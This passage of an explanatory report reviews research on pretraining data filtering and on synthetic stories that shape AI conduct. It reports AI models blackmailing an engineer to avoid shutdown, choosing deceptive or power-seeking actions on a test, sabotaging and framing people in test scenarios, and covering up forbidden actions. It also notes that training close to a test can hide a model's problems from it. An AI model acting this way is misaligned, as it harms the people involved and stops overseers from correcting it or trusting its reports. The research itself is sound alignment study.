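Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The use of filters doesn't establish that a commercial model lacks a particular body of hazardous knowledge. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which topics the developer removes, how many relevant documents the filter misses, and what the model can do after someone tries to teach it the subject.

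Developers that keep their weights private also have less reason to filter strictly. They can watch for misuse while the model is running, and they would lose customers in medicine and biology if the model knew little about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford point out that people have found easy ways around such monitoring too.

Some developers have also begun to alter pretraining data to change how a model behaves. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its safeguards, and is strengthening its pretraining data to make its models better aligned. An aligned model acts as its developers intend, even when misbehaving would help it reach a goal.

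### Whether text about AI shapes how models behave

Web text about AI includes novels in which machines turn on their makers, news about chatbots that went wrong and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A base model that continues a conversation with "an AI assistant" must predict what such an assistant would do, and it can draw on all of this material. Some researchers therefore worry that training on text about misbehaving AI could help cause models to misbehave, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

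Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. Their baseline started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained. For the second version, they removed text about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For the other two versions, they kept all the web text and added machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in risky situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries.

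The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would serve an AI system's own goals. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI system's own goals. The researchers had generated thousands of matching documents for 2,671 questions and none for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of questions on which each base model chose the harmful action.

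| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions without matching documents. The evidence that bad examples make models worse is much weaker. They raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, but random picks would be harmful 50% of the time, so the model ended up at about chance, without a clear preference for harm. On questions without matching documents, the bad examples had no effect.

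Removing text about AI had a clear benefit, but the filter took out neutral and favourable discussion as well as hostile discussion, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing portrayals of evil robots. The filtered model may also have learned so little about AI systems with goals of their own that the harmful options made less sense as continuations.

### What remains after further training

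The four models then went through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model that had trained on good examples. Ordinary post-training therefore did not erase the effect of the pretraining data.

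Without that instruction, post-training raised the best model's rate of harmful choices from 9% to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples in post-training covered other problems, such as toxic requests, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. The model with added bad examples ended up choosing the harmful action less often than the baseline did. They suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which could make it easier for post-training to suppress. However, bad examples added late in training did have a lasting harmful effect.

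Timing mattered less for good examples. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base model training, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% for the model that received about ten times as many throughout that training. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without another full pretraining run.

The researchers describe the loss of general ability as small. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when they added the good examples. But the model that received them throughout scored 11 percentage points lower on each of two tests, one on school science and one on everyday physical reasoning. Some of this may be chance, because they trained each version only once, but a commercial developer would want to rule out a loss of that size before using the method.

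The tests also had models choose between two written options, and a model that picks the honest action in a questionnaire may act differently when it uses tools over many hours. These models were not capable enough to be tested that way. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

### Stories and reasons in Claude's training

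Anthropic has tried a related approach on much stronger models. In an earlier Anthropic test that placed models in fictional dilemmas, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models did this. They considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a lack of safety training for situations where the model had to act on its own. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so in those situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave.

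Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, which suggests that it treated the prompt as the start of a story about a different AI. Kutasov and colleagues think its expectations about how such an AI behaves most likely came from science fiction.

Researchers further trained base models on machine-written stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The stories did not deal with blackmail or resemble the test scenarios. After some ordinary chat training, models trained on 14 million tokens of these stories misbehaved significantly less than models trained without them. A larger collection of stories, combined with documents about the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, during which the models'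 conduct continued to improve.

The researchers also compared different kinds of example conversation for Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved across three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Example conversations | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
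| More of these explained examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last result is the most interesting, because the AI in those conversations only gives advice and never faces a temptation itself. Training on explanations therefore seems to have taught the model something more general than which option to avoid. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19% instead of 1%.

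Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on examples close to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A developer who trains a model on examples close to a test can therefore make the test unable to detect a problem that the model still has.

These experiments give fairly strong evidence that stories and explanations can improve a model's conduct. They provide less evidence about what the original web data caused, because Kutasov and colleagues added documents after pretraining and removed nothing. Tice and colleagues provide more direct evidence, but from much weaker models. Anthropic wrote the constitution, trained the models and designed most of the tests, so replication by another developer would be valuable.

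Even at Anthropic, optimism about alignment training had fallen by the end of the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the training often generalizes poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

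This conflicts less with the results of Kutasov and colleagues than it first seems. They too found that training can fix one test and leave related problems in place, and they showed that their best methods worked on a limited range of scenarios. Their models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can evidently learn a description of good character without fully applying it to itself.

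Lindsey's team now spends much of its effort tracing the causes of such incidents from the models' internal numbers. Retraining a model on altered data would test a suspected cause more directly, but nobody could afford to do that at full scale for every incident.

### Why conduct responds better to added text

Removing data worked well for limiting what models know about biology and medicine, but adding good examples worked much better for improving how they behave. This is probably because a model can't describe a laboratory technique from memory if it never learned it, but it will still act in a dangerous situation even if it has never read about AI in one. It will then rely on whatever it has learned about people, companies and fictional characters.

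Removing bad examples may also remove something useful. Rathi and Radford mention earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach how to respond to toxic requests. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the most effective documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the model learned about both the harmful option and its rejection. The problem did not arise for medical knowledge, where the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

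Filtering is meant to stop people from using a model to do harm, while adding good examples is meant to stop the model from doing harm of its own accord. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had to test filtering against deliberate attacks. Good examples would do little against someone who downloads the model and trains it to behave badly, although Tice and colleagues found that their effect survived further training that had no harmful purpose.

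The models that researchers trained from scratch on altered data were all small, with at most 1.8 billion weights for the token filter and 6.9 billion for the other experiments. The larger ones trained on about 550 billion tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what Arcee used for Trinity Large. None of these models went through the long reinforcement learning that now shapes leading models. Only Kutasov and colleagues worked with models of commercial strength. Anthropic has used their methods in every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, but the researchers have no systematic evidence of how the effects change with model size.

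Filtering out hazardous knowledge could work better or worse on larger models. The medical experiments suggest that filtering sets a large model back further than a small one, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. But a large model may also be better at inferring a missing fact from the biology that remains in the data.
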